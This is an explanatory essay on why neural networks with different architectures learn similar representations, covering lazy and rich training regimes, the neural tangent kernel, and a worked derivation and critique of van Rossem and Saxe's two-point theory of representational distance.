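# Why different neural networks learn similar representations: smooth maps, expressivity and small initial weights

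## What a learned representation is and why the starting weights matter

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers made of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The last layer gives the output, perhaps one score for "cat" and another for "dog", and the layers before it are called hidden layers. The values of a hidden layer's units for a given input are called activations, and the list of these values is the network's representation of that input at that layer. A layer of 500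 units therefore represents each input as a point in a 500-dimensional space, where some inputs lie close together and others far apart.

Networks with quite different designs, trained on the same data, often arrange that data in similar ways. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) lists reports of this similarity across random starting weights, network widths, architectures and training objectives. The similarity needs explaining because the training data specify only what the output should be. One possible explanation, from *When Representations Align* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2024), is that if a network is flexible enough to act as almost any smooth function and its weights start small, arranging the data according to the task may be the fastest way to fit it.

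### Training, and why it has many solutions

Training starts from random weights, whose typical size is the initial weight scale. A loss function measures how wrong the outputs are. For inputs xᵢ with targets yᵢ, van Rossem and Saxe use the mean squared error,

L = ½ ⟨‖f(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖²⟩,

where f is the network and the angle brackets denote an average over the dataset. Gradient descent then nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply, Δθ = −η∇L, where θ stands for the weights, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to them, and η, the learning rate, for the size of the step. After many such steps the loss is small. Practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step.

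We can split a network at the hidden layer of interest into an encoder, which maps the input to that layer, and a decoder, which maps that layer to the output. The loss depends only on the two combined. For example, doubling every hidden activation and halving the weights applied to them changes neither the output nor the loss. The data alone therefore cannot determine the representation, so something about the training process has to.

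The outputs on new examples are underdetermined too. Modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning that they have more weights than training examples, and can fit the same examples in many different ways. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known demonstration. It used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. The network was a reduced version of the image classifier Inception with about 1.65 million weights, or 33 per training image. Trained on the correct labels, with nothing added to discourage complicated fits, it classified every training image correctly and 85.75% of the test images. When the labels were replaced with random ones, the same network with the same training settings again fitted every training image, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about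 what guessing among ten classes would give. The paper also proves that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input numbers each.

So the network has ample capacity to memorise. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) showed that memorising solutions also exist for the correct labels and that gradient descent can reach them. They trained ResNet18, another image classifier, on random labels, then continued from those weights on the correct labels. It reached 100% training accuracy but only 56.0% test accuracy. The same network trained from ordinary random weights also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 84.8%. Training from the random-label weights moved the weights by only about a fifth of their overall size, compared with roughly 95% from the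 random start, so gradient descent had changed the memorising solution just enough to fit the new labels.

The gap nearly vanished when Liu and colleagues added randomly cropped and flipped images and a penalty on large weights, with 94.7% from the random start and 94.2% from the bad one. These techniques, known as regularisation, clearly matter in practice, but they cannot be the whole explanation, since the 84.8% was reached without them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that fitting the training data perfectly so often does no harm.

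### Lazy and rich training

Liu and colleagues varied where training starts. The size of the starting weights also matters, and its effect is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer of n units and an adjustable multiplier α on the output:

f(x) = (α/n) Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x).

Here wᵢ is the vector of weights into unit i, and aᵢ is the weight out of it. Simon and colleagues trained such a network with 200 units to imitate a "teacher" network with three. With α = 0.1, the incoming weights grew substantially and their directions clustered around those of the three teacher units. With α = 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly changed.

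A network with one hidden unit shows why. Let the input be 1, and let the incoming weight u and the outgoing weight v both start at 1. The output is f = α(uv − 1), where α is a multiplier and subtracting 1 makes the output start at zero. If the target is 1, training must bring uv to 1 + 1/α. Gradient descent updates u and v symmetrically, so they stay equal. With α = 100, each ends at √1.01, or about 1.005, and the hidden activation changes by half a percent. With α = 0.1, each ends at √11, or about 3.3. The larger the multiplier, the less the weights have to change to produce the same change in output.

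Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named the first behaviour lazy training and proved that it is general. A shift of size Δ in the weights has a direct effect of order αΔ on the output, with a correction of order αΔ² due to curvature. If the output has to change by about 1, then Δ is about 1/α and the correction is also about 1/α, which vanishes as α grows. The network then behaves as a linear function of its weights, though still a nonlinear function of its input. The proof needs an initial output near zero, so the large multiplier makes training lazy, not a large output. One way to keep the initial output near zero is to create the units in pairs with identical incoming and opposite outgoing weights, so that their contributions cancel.

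Representations barely change from their random starting values in the lazy regime, but in the rich regime they change substantially and come to reflect the task. Scaling up the initial weights has the same effect as raising α. In a ReLU network with q layers and no constant terms, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the output by λ^q, so making the weights of a 20-layer network 10% larger makes its output almost seven times as large.

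*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) shows exactly how the regime affects the solution in a very simple model, a linear regression in which each coefficient is the difference of two squared weights. Among all the sets of coefficients that fit the data, large starting weights lead to the one with the smallest sum of squares. Vanishingly small starting weights lead to the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours rules that use few inputs. If the true rule uses r of d available inputs, training from small weights needs on the order of r log d examples to find it, whereas training from large weights needs on the order of d.

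They also found that the relative sizes of the initial weights affect the solution in the limit of large initial weights but not in the limit of small ones, which bears more directly on why networks might agree. Woodworth and colleagues saw the same pattern in ReLU networks with 10,000 hidden units fitted to points on a curve. Networks that started with small weights joined the points with straight segments, however the weights were balanced between the two layers. When the initial weights were large, the shape of the fitted curve changed with that balance.

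Experiments on real images also support this, with some caveats. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, a network with 5,000 hidden units made about 1.4% test errors from small or ordinary starting weights and about 2.4% from large ones. The gap is modest, but every network had fitted the training set completely, so differences in training fit can't explain it. Chizat and colleagues found a far bigger drop in test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with lazy networks, from 89.7% to 61.7% for one standard network (VGG-11) and from 91.0% to 56.7% for a ResNet. However, the lazy networks classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of the *training* images correctly, so their low test accuracy is little evidence about overfitting.

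How small the starting weights must be to avoid the lazy regime depends on the architecture and the length of training. In a related model, Woodworth and colleagues found that the regime depends on the initial output scale times the square root of the width, so a wide network can be lazy even when its outputs start small. In their experiments, standard initialisation put networks right at the edge of the lazy regime. For deep linear classifiers, *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) notes that infinitely long training reaches the rich solution even from arbitrarily large weights.

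### The neural tangent kernel and its limits

Lazy training has one great attraction for theorists, which is that they can solve it. Suppose gradient descent takes a step on a single example x′ with target y′. To first order, the output at some other input x changes by −η (f(x′) − y′) K(x, x′), where

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

and ∇f is the slope of the output with respect to the weights. This K is the neural tangent kernel. It describes how far correcting the output on one input also shifts the output on another. In general K changes as the weights change. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that under their scaling of the weights it stops changing as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, and that it converges to a fixed function which depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the variance of its initial weights. With K constant, the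 outputs under squared error follow a linear differential equation with a known solution.

If K never changes, the architecture and random starting weights determine which inputs count as similar before training begins, so a constant K cannot explain learned features. Jacot and colleagues noted that each hidden activation changes less during training as width grows, and that only the sum of very many tiny changes alters the output. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) showed the consequence using Word2Vec, a method that assigns vectors to words so that related words lie close together. The vectors for American cities and states were essentially randomly scattered in the kernel limit, but cities separated from states in a limit that permits feature learning.

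This depends on how the network's output is scaled, not on width alone. Jacot and colleagues divide the sum over hidden units by √n, which sets α = √n in the formula above, so the multiplier grows with the network. Dividing by n instead keeps α fixed, and the weights have to move. Yang and Hu extended this idea to deep networks with the maximal update parameterisation. Its rules scale each layer's weights and learning rate with width so that every layer changes as much as it can while the outputs stay bounded. They also proved that, within a broad family of scalings, any stable infinite-width limit in which the network learns at all either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. Van Rossem and Saxe want a description of the rich regime that depends as little on architecture as the kernel theory does.

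### What it means for two representations to be alike

Comparing two hidden layers unit by unit generally makes little sense, because the layers may differ in size and there is no reason for unit 17 in one network to correspond to unit 17 in another. Researchers instead use several methods to compare the arrangement of the same inputs in the two layers' activation spaces.

- **Pairwise distances.** Compute the distance between the hidden vectors of every pair of inputs in each network, then check how well the two lists of distances correlate. Rotating or shifting a whole representation makes no difference.
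- **Rotations.** Centre the two sets of points, usually bring them to a common scale, and find the rotation or reflection that best lays one set over the other. The remaining mismatch is the score. If all the distances match exactly, an exact overlay exists, so this method and the comparison of distances disagree only about how to grade imperfect matches.
- **Linear fits.** Find the matrix that best predicts one network's hidden vectors from the other's. This is more lenient, since it also ignores stretching. It needs testing on inputs left out of the fit, because with enough units a matrix can match any finite set of points.

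A linear fit and a comparison of distances can disagree about whether two representations match, even with only four inputs. Suppose one network with two hidden units places the inputs at the corners of a square, (±1, ±1), and another places them at the corners of a rectangle, (±1, ±10). A linear map takes one set of points exactly onto the other, but their relative distances differ because the rectangle is ten times as long as it is wide. Whether the networks have "the same" representation depends on what one wants to know. For real models too, Simon and colleagues caution that the apparent convergence of representations depends crucially on the measure.

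Rotating the square by 45 degrees preserves every distance but changes how the units respond. Before the rotation, each unit was positive for two inputs and negative for the other two. Afterward, each unit is zero for two of the four inputs. Two representations can therefore have the same geometry even when their individual units behave quite differently.

"Universality", the usual word for such recurrence across networks, can therefore mean at least three things. Networks may obey the same training dynamics, so that one equation describes how their representations move, perhaps after fitting a constant or two for each network. They may end with the same geometry. Or a unit in one network may have a counterpart in another that responds to the same inputs. Networks with the same dynamics can still end with different geometries, because their fitted constants and starting points may differ,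 and networks can also reach the same geometry by different routes. Van Rossem and Saxe's theory concerns dynamics and distances and makes no prediction about individual units.

Why different networks learn similar representations is a separate question from why networks that could memorise their training examples so often find solutions that work on new ones. Representations can be similar without any learning. Very wide networks of the same design with random, untrained hidden layers already have nearly the same distances between inputs, because averages over many random units settle to the same values. Two networks can also compute exactly the same function, and so make the same predictions on new data, from hidden layers with different geometry, as long as each decoder compensates for its encoder. Small starting weights may help explain both similarity and generalisation. Comparing hidden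 layers can test whether small weights make representations more similar, but only performance on examples outside the training set can show whether they reduce overfitting.

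## Two data points: deriving the theory

Gradient descent changes a network's weights, which play different roles in different architectures. A theory of learning that applies to any architecture therefore has to describe training without referring to the weights. Van Rossem and Saxe found no way to do this in general, so they considered only two data points whose representations lie close together. A smooth network is almost linear over such a short distance, so a few numbers are enough to describe it there. The equations for those numbers lead to a formula for the final distance between the two representations.

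### From a network to a few slopes

The two inputs are x₁ and x₂, with targets y₁ and y₂. Their differences are Δx = x₂ − x₁ and Δy = y₂ − y₁. The loss is the mean squared error. This is a restriction, since most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which would change the equations below.

The theory also requires small learning steps. As the learning rate η shrinks, the steps approach a smooth path on which each weight θ changes at the rate −(1/τ) ∂L/∂θ, with τ = 1/η. This idealisation, called gradient flow, leaves out momentum, any penalty on large weights and the noise from random batches. It also leaves out Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, and the equations fit networks trained with Adam rather poorly.

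Next, split the network into an encoder h and a decoder y with separate weights. Assume that both are smooth and that the two points are close enough for a linear approximation around their midpoint:

h(x₂) ≈ h̄ + ½ D_h Δx and h(x₁) ≈ h̄ − ½ D_h Δx.

Here h̄ is the representation of the midpoint, and D_h is the encoder's matrix of slopes, which contains the rate of change of every hidden activation with respect to every input number. With D_y as the corresponding matrix for the decoder and ȳ as the output at the midpoint, the two predictions are ȳ + ½ D_y D_h Δx and ȳ − ½ D_y D_h Δx. Two vectors now matter most:

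- dh = D_h Δx, the difference between the two representations, whose length ‖dh‖ is the representational distance;
- dy = D_y dh, the difference between the two predictions.

With two points, this approximation can always match the decoder's outputs, because a straight line passes through any two values. Its restrictive assumption is that the decoder has the same slope at both representations, so that a small change to either one changes the output by the amount the line predicts. That is plausible only while the representations are near each other. Small initial weights help keep them close, because each layer of an ordinary network then shrinks the distances between its inputs. Van Rossem and Saxe note that this is an assumption about architecture, since small weights need not produce small distances in a network with a sufficiently unusual design.

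Substituting the two predictions into the loss gives

L = ½ ‖ȳ − (y₁ + y₂)/2‖² + ⅛ ‖dy − Δy‖².

The loss therefore splits into an error in the average output and an error in the gap between outputs. In the theory, the average output approaches the average target exponentially and has no effect on the gap. Only the term containing dy affects the representational distance.

### The main assumption

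The changes in D_h and D_y during training depend on the weights that produce them. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of D_h, written as a vector, with respect to the encoder's weights. If we ignore the midpoint's movement, then by the chain rule a small gradient step changes this vector by −η J Jᵀ ∂L/∂D_h. The matrix J Jᵀ depends on the architecture, and it generally changes as the weights change.

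Van Rossem and Saxe replace this matrix with a constant. They apply gradient descent directly to the slopes, as though the slopes were the weights:

dD_h/dt = −(1/τ_h) ∂L/∂D_h and dD_y/dt = −(1/τ_y) ∂L/∂D_y.

This is the main modelling assumption. The effective learning rates 1/τ_h and 1/τ_y represent all the effects of the architecture and have to be fitted to each network. (The midpoint output has its own rate, which affects the loss curve but not the distance.) The equations are the same as those of a two-layer linear network with a different learning rate in each layer, but here they describe only the neighbourhood of two points in a network that may be highly nonlinear.

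The justification is expressivity. Universal approximation theorems show that a nonlinear network with enough units can approximate any smooth function as closely as desired, at least over a bounded region. A large enough network can therefore realise whatever slopes and midpoint output the equations require. In a later paper on recurrent networks, *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) claim on this basis only that they are modelling a simple behaviour that any expressive network can exhibit in principle.

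The theorems don't explain how a network gets to those slopes. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, "A universal approximation theorem is not a training theorem." Gradient descent may not find the weights constructed in the proofs. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (2021) proves that, for classes of functions that networks approximate well, no algorithm working from sampled values, including stochastic gradient descent, can match the theoretical rate of improvement if the error has to be small everywhere. This result doesn't refute the two-point theory, because learning a whole function is much harder than fitting two points, but it does mean that the existence of good weights is weak evidence about training.

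*Growing Tiny Networks* (2024) offers a more useful notion of expressivity. A network lacks it when small weight adjustments cannot produce the change to its function that would best reduce the loss. This is closer to what van Rossem and Saxe need, because it concerns movement from the current weights, but it is still not quite enough. Suppose a slope D is the cube of a single weight s. D can take any value and, except at exactly zero, small adjustments to s can produce any small change in D. Yet gradient descent on s changes D at a rate proportional to D^(4/3) times the slope of the loss, so a small D hardly moves at first and then speeds up. A deep encoder multiplies the effects of many layers and could easily behave like this, in which case no constant τ_h would be exactly right.

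When the 2025 paper describes gradient descent on the slopes as the unique choice of dynamics that does not depend on the weights, it assumes that the slopes are the right quantities to descend on. The cube example shows that choosing different quantities gives different dynamics. The assumption is best treated as a guess to test against real networks, and Van Rossem and Saxe's fits to a range of architectures are the main evidence for it.

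### Three equations

Differentiating the loss gives

dD_h/dt = −(1/2τ_h) D_yᵀ (dy − Δy) Δxᵀ

dD_y/dt = −(1/2τ_y) (dy − Δy) dhᵀ,

where ᵀ marks a transposed matrix or vector. (Averaging over two points actually gives a factor of ¼ where van Rossem and Saxe print ½. This doubles both fitted time constants or halves them, and their ratio stays the same.) Both rates contain the error dy − Δy, so both maps stop changing once the predicted gap equals the target gap.

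One more condition makes these matrix equations manageable. Van Rossem and Saxe consider only solutions in which the two representations move straight towards each other or straight apart, so that dh changes in length but does not rotate. Three numbers then describe the pair: ‖dh‖², ‖dy‖² and

w = ‖dy‖² − dy · Δy.

The sign of w determines which way the representations move. If the predicted gap points in the right direction but is too small, w is negative and they move apart. If the predicted gap is too large, or points away from the target gap, w is positive and they move together. The equations are

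d‖dh‖²/dt = −(1/τ_h) ‖Δx‖² w

d‖dy‖²/dt = −w [ (1/τ_y) ‖dh‖² + (1/τ_h) ‖Δx‖² ‖dy‖²/‖dh‖² ]

dw/dt = −(1/2τ_y) (3w − ‖dy‖² + ‖Δy‖²) ‖dh‖² − (1/2τ_h) ‖Δx‖² (‖dy‖² + w) w/‖dh‖².

The equation for the distance follows from dh = D_h Δx, which changes at the rate −(1/2τ_h) ‖Δx‖² D_yᵀ (dy − Δy). The rate of change of ‖dh‖² is twice the dot product of dh with this rate. Because D_y dh = dy, the dot product contains dy · (dy − Δy), which is w.

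The other two equations are derived the same way, but they also require that dh not rotate. The predicted gap dy can change because the decoder's slopes change or because dh changes. If dh changes only in length, this only rescales dy, so the three equations depend only on the quantities they describe, the data and the two constants. If dh could rotate, we would also have to track the decoder's response in every new direction.

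Ruling out rotation is not reasonable at the very start of training. In a hidden layer with 500 units, the direction that separates two representations is typically almost perpendicular to the direction to which a random decoder responds, so the pair has to rotate before it can make much progress. But there is good evidence that, with small starting weights, most of this rotation happens early. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021) found that the features turn towards the task while the loss has barely changed, and named this silent alignment. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) derived the two stages from a random start. The directions align within a time that does not depend on how small the starting weights are. The loss falls later, after a time that grows with the logarithm of 1/ρ, where ρ is proportional to the squared size of the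 starting weights.

The silent alignment result assumes inputs with equal variance in every direction, and *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* found that uneven data can interfere with the effect. This matters little for an isolated pair, which has only one input direction to learn, but it could matter a lot in a real dataset. Silent alignment also doesn't help when the starting weights are large, because the loss then begins to fall at once. The no-rotation condition is therefore much easier to defend for small starting weights than for large ones.

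### What training conserves

The three equations have no general closed-form solution, but we can find the final distance without one. The easiest way is to track how much each half of the network stretches the gap between the two points. The encoder's squared gain is ‖dh‖²/‖Δx‖², and the decoder's is ‖dy‖²/‖dh‖². By the first equation, the encoder's squared gain changes at the rate −w/τ_h. When we apply the quotient rule to the first two equations, most of the terms cancel, and we find that the decoder's squared gain changes at the rate −w/τ_y.

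The two rates differ only by a constant factor, so the combination

‖dy‖²/‖dh‖² − (τ_h/τ_y) ‖dh‖²/‖Δx‖²

keeps its initial value throughout training. If the effective learning rates are equal, this is simply the difference between the squared gains. Both gains may grow a hundredfold, but the difference between their squares stays what it was at the start.

Now suppose that training has finished and the representations have not merged. Nothing is moving, so w = 0, and the third equation then requires ‖dy‖ = ‖Δy‖. Together these imply that dy = Δy, which means that the network has fitted both points exactly. The product of the two squared gains must therefore be ‖Δy‖²/‖Δx‖². So the data determine the product of the squared gains and the starting weights determine their (weighted) difference, which is enough to find both. Setting ‖dy‖² to ‖Δy‖² in the conserved quantity and rearranging gives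 a quadratic equation for the squared distance,

‖dh‖⁴ − A_high ‖dh‖² − A_low² = 0,

with

A_high = ‖dh(0)‖² − (τ_y/τ_h) ‖Δx‖² ‖dy(0)‖²/‖dh(0)‖²

A_low = √(τ_y/τ_h) ‖Δx‖ ‖Δy‖.

Only one root is positive when the targets differ:

‖dh(∞)‖² = A_high/2 + √(A_high²/4 + A_low²).

Van Rossem and Saxe also found that the two representations return to this distance after a small disturbance. If the two data points have different targets, merged representations are unstable, because some small disturbances grow.

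The final squared distance depends on the random start only through A_high and on the targets only through A_low. When the initial gains are small, A_high is close to zero, so the final squared distance is close to A_low. In that case, doubling either the input gap or the target gap doubles the squared distance. Van Rossem and Saxe also treat the initial gains as random numbers whose average and spread are both proportional to an overall scale, and show that the randomness in the final distance vanishes as that scale goes to zero.

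The theory suggests why different networks might learn similar representations. When the initial weights are small, the architecture affects the final distance only through √(τ_y/τ_h). If this factor is the same for every pair of inputs within each network, two networks with different architectures would have the same pattern of distances up to an overall scale, so their distances would be perfectly correlated. But the derivation covers only one pair at a time, and gives no reason to expect a network to have the same effective learning rates for all pairs.

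A related result suggests that the square-root formula also applies beyond the two-point set-up. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a linear autoencoder, a linear network that learns to reproduce its input through a hidden layer. Gradient flow in this network conserves a matrix version of the same quantity, and the final geometry follows (λ + √(λ² + 4))/2. Setting λ = A_high/A_low and multiplying by A_low recovers van Rossem and Saxe's formula. More training data does not remove the influence of the autoencoder's random initial weights. Penalizing large weights or forcing the decoder to be the transpose of the encoder removes it, and starting with small weights nearly does.

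Shi and colleagues also point out that finite steps and momentum change the conserved quantity during training. Batch noise may matter even more. In the linear network studied in *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network* (2024), the final alignment between layers depended strongly on the starting weights under plain gradient descent but hardly at all under stochastic gradient descent, even when the noise was very small. Ordinary training might therefore erase the influence of the starting weights in ways that gradient flow cannot. This possibility makes the formula's prediction less reliable for large starting weights than for small ones, which have little influence to erase.

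### A worked example

Let the inputs and outputs be single numbers with Δx = 0.5 and Δy = 1, and let τ_h = τ_y. Then A_low = 0.5. Suppose that one random seed gives the encoder a squared gain of 0.02 and the decoder a squared gain of 0.01. The squared distance starts at 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, and

A_high = (0.02 − 0.01) × 0.25 = 0.0025

‖dh(∞)‖² = 0.00125 + √(0.0000016 + 0.25) ≈ 0.501.

If another seed swaps the two gains, A_high becomes −0.0025 and the final squared distance is about 0.499. The two seeds' initial squared distances differ by a factor of two, but their final squared distances are within half a percent of each other.

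When all the squared gains are a thousand times larger, squared gains of 20 for the encoder and 10 for the decoder give an A_high of 2.5 and a final squared distance of about 2.60. Swapping the two gains gives a final squared distance of about 0.096. Both networks fit the same two points perfectly, but the squared distance in the first is 27 times as large as in the second.

The gains show why. Their squares must end with a product of (1/0.5)² = 4. From the small start, the squared gains grow to about 2.005 and 1.995, nearly equal because they can differ by only 0.01. From the large start, they have to differ by 10, so they must end at about 10.39 and 0.39. The seed determines which half of the network gets the larger gain.

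The final distance therefore depends more on the imbalance between encoder and decoder than on the size of the initial weights. If both squared gains started at 20, A_high would be zero and the squared distance would end at exactly 0.5, as it would with vanishingly small initial weights. Small initial weights guarantee a small imbalance, which large ones may or may not have.

The example also shows that in this theory, learning from large initial weights need not be lazy in the sense of leaving representations almost unchanged. The squared distance falls from 5 to 2.60 with one seed and from 2.5 to 0.096 with the other. The final distance depends on the starting weights but can be far from the starting distance. The final and starting distances are close only if the encoder's gain is much larger than the decoder's and A_high is much larger than A_low. Van Rossem and Saxe say that their two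 regimes closely resemble rich and lazy learning, which seems about right. The linear approximation is also less reliable at starting distances this large, so the figures for large gains illustrate the formula and may not describe any real network.

### When the targets agree

If the two points have the same target, A_low is zero and the formula reduces to the larger of A_high and zero. The table compares this with the earlier case for each of the four starts.

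| Squared gains at the start (encoder, decoder) | Initial ‖dh‖² | Final ‖dh‖², Δy = 1 | Final ‖dh‖², Δy = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.501 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01, 0.02 | 0.0025 | 0.499 | 0 |
| 20, 10 | 5 | 2.60 | 2.5 |
| 10, 20 | 2.5 | 0.096 | 0 |

When the initial weights are small, two points with the same target end up much closer together than two points with different targets, and the squared distances in the top row differ by a factor of 200. The network keeps the distinctions that affect the output and hardly represents the others, which is the structure van Rossem and Saxe have in mind. When the initial weights are large, with gains of 20 and 10, the squared distances in the two cases end at 2.60 and 2.5, so the targets make almost no difference.

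An exact merger, with a final distance of zero, happens whenever τ_y times the decoder's squared gain is at least τ_h times the encoder's squared gain. This condition can hold at any scale. Small weights alone do not ensure an exact merger, as the remaining distance of 0.0025 shows.

With equal targets the equations also have an exact solution over time:

‖dh(t)‖² = A_high / [1 + (A_high/‖dh(0)‖² − 1) e^(−A_high t/τ_y)].

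Equation 39 of van Rossem and Saxe's paper omits 1/τ_y from the exponent. The error changes how long the pair takes to reach its final distance, but not the distance itself.

With τ_h = τ_y = 1 and the small initialization, with gains of 0.01 and 0.02, the squared distance between two points with equal targets eventually shrinks by a factor of e about every 400 units of time. If the targets differ by 1 and the initial outputs differ in the right direction, the squared distance grows by a factor of e about every two units, and the network has learned half the target gap after about ten units. So in this theory, points with the same target are close together because they start close and roughly stay there, not because small weights pull them together quickly. Points with different targets also start close but move apart.

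The model is also symmetric in the two points, because its linear approximation stays centred on their moving midpoint. In the 2025 paper, van Rossem and Saxe fix the centre instead and let the two representations move at different speeds. Two points with the same target can then move apart before they merge, which is impossible in the original version.

### Is structured learning faster than memorising?

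Van Rossem and Saxe explain their result by considering two data points. Suppose both have the same target and the network already gives the right output for one of them. Training can correct the other by changing the decoder's output at that point's representation, or by changing the encoder so that the representation moves towards that of the first point. Because the decoder is continuous, moving the representation also brings its output closer to the right answer. If the two points have different targets, the network cannot fit both while they share a representation, so training forces their representations apart.

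They suggest that such interactions may be numerous enough in a large dataset to dominate learning. Arranging the data by target could then be the fastest way to reduce the loss. Since gradient descent "looks for the fastest way to minimize the loss", a network with small initial weights may learn structure instead of overfitting. They present this argument tentatively and do not prove it.

The two-point equations cannot establish it, for at least two reasons. First, nothing in them corresponds to overfitting, because both points are in the training set, the network fits both perfectly from almost any initialization, and there is no third point to test it on.

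Small weights do not make moving the representations a faster correction than changing the decoder. In the equation for ‖dy‖², the term with 1/τ_y is the decoder's contribution and the term with 1/τ_h is the encoder's. When the effective learning rates are equal, the ratio of the decoder's contribution to the encoder's equals the ratio of the encoder's squared gain to the decoder's. If the encoder's squared gain is 0.02 and the decoder's is 0.01, changes in the decoder account for two thirds of the correction and movement of the representations for one third. Multiplying both squared gains by a thousand does not change these shares.

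Any advantage in speed therefore has to come from having many points. If 100 inputs have nearly identical representations and each needs its output raised by 1, a change to the decoder that helps one helps them all, so the 100 pushes add up. If the required changes are instead randomly up or down, most of the pushes cancel. The net push is then typically about 10, in a direction that is wrong for nearly half of the inputs, and the network must separate the representations before it can fit the targets. This suggests that when representations start close together, the network can learn a shared rule faster than it can memorize individual exceptions.

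The solution that a network learns faster at first may not be the one it ends up with. Gradient descent follows the steepest slope at each moment, which may not be the quickest route to zero loss. The network could also memorise later if that would reduce the loss further.

Recent experiments find that learning structure is usually faster than memorising. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained convolutional networks on different amounts of CIFAR-10 and counted how many times a network had to see each image before it fitted 95% of the training set. Extrapolated to very large datasets, the count was about 10 for true labels and 35 for random ones. Networks that started from different random weights made similar predictions on unseen images after learning the true labels, but disagreed after memorising the same random labels.

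However, they also found that networks needed fewer presentations per image to learn random labels as the dataset grew, even when the images were pure noise. Examples can evidently speed up one another's learning even when they share no rule. So this kind of interaction between data points, which is central to van Rossem and Saxe's account, does not by itself imply that a network is learning structure.

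*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) compares learning a rule with memorisation within a single training run, whereas Attri and Guth compared separate tasks. Small transformers were trained to produce a 6 × 6 table of scores for matching two short strings of letters. The strings determine the table, but each answer also ended in four random bits that the network could only memorise. With large training sets, the networks fitted the whole table before the four bits, but with small ones they fitted both at about the same time and did badly on new strings. This agrees with van Rossem and Saxe's suggestion that the interactions have to be numerous. But the paper did not study the initial weight scale, which is the other half of the claim.

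The scale does matter in Montanari and Urbani's *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (2025), which analyzes networks with m hidden units and noisy targets that depend on a single direction in the input. A network with small initial output weights learns that direction in a time that does not grow with m, and starts to overfit only after a time proportional to m. If the output weights start about √m times larger and exceed a certain threshold, the network fits the noise without this delay. The analysis relies on an approximation from statistical physics, but its predictions agreed well with simulations of real two-layer networks.

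But if training from small weights continues for long enough, the same networks also fit the noise. Their test error rises, and they lose the direction they had learned. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found much the same in diffusion models, which learn to generate images or other data by removing noise. How long these models took to start producing good samples did not depend on the size of the training set, but how long they took to start memorising grew in proportion to it. Below a certain dataset size, they always memorised eventually.

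Speed can therefore explain what a network learns first, but not always what it ends up with. In both of these cases, memorising reduced the training loss below what the structured solution could reach, so longer training eventually favoured it. The argument from speed is most convincing when the structured solution fits every training example exactly, as it can when the targets contain no noise, because the gradient then vanishes and further training doesn't push the network to memorise. Even then, the order can be reversed. The recurrent networks in van Rossem and Saxe's 2025 paper first memorised their training sequences separately, and merged the representations only once the training loss was close to zero.

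## Two data points in many network designs: testing the theory

The two-point theory holds only if two constants can replace all the details of a network's architecture. To test this, van Rossem and Saxe trained networks of many designs on two data points, fitted the two constants to each network and compared the theory's curves with the actual ones. The inputs were −1 and −0.5 and the targets were 0.6 and 1.6, so Δx = 0.5 and Δy = 1, as in the worked example above.

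The default network had 20 fully connected hidden layers of 500 units. Its activation function was leaky ReLU, which multiplies a negative sum by a small constant instead of setting it to zero as ReLU does. The variants changed the connections or the activation function. In the convolutional network, each unit reads only a small window of the previous layer. Skip connections carry activations past the next two layers, and dropout switches off a random tenth of the units at each step. Tanh maps every sum to a value between −1 and 1, while ELU and Swish are smoother versions of ReLU. Van Rossem and Saxe trained all the networks with stochastic gradient descent and measured the representation at the middle layer.

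| Network | Hidden layers | Gain (sets the initial weight scale) | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (leaky ReLU) | 20 | 1.0 | 0.005 |
| Convolutional | 10 | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| Skip connections | 20 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Shallow | 2 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Narrow (50 units per layer) | 20 | 1.05 | 0.005 |
| Dropout | 10 | 1.0 | 0.005 |
| Linear | 20 | 0.85 | 0.00125 |
| ReLU | 20 | 1.0 | 0.005 |
| ELU | 20 | 0.95 | 0.00045 |
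| Tanh | 20 | 0.85 | 0.00125 |
| Swish | 20 | 1.7 | 0.0025 |

### Fitting the curves

Given starting values for ‖dh‖², ‖dy‖² and w, the three equations produce a curve for each quantity during training. Van Rossem and Saxe chose 1/τ_h and 1/τ_y to minimise the squared difference between these curves and the network's, summed over all three quantities and 6,000 epochs (passes through the data). The theory matched all three curves quite well for every design. With one more fitted constant, for the average output, it also modelled the training loss.

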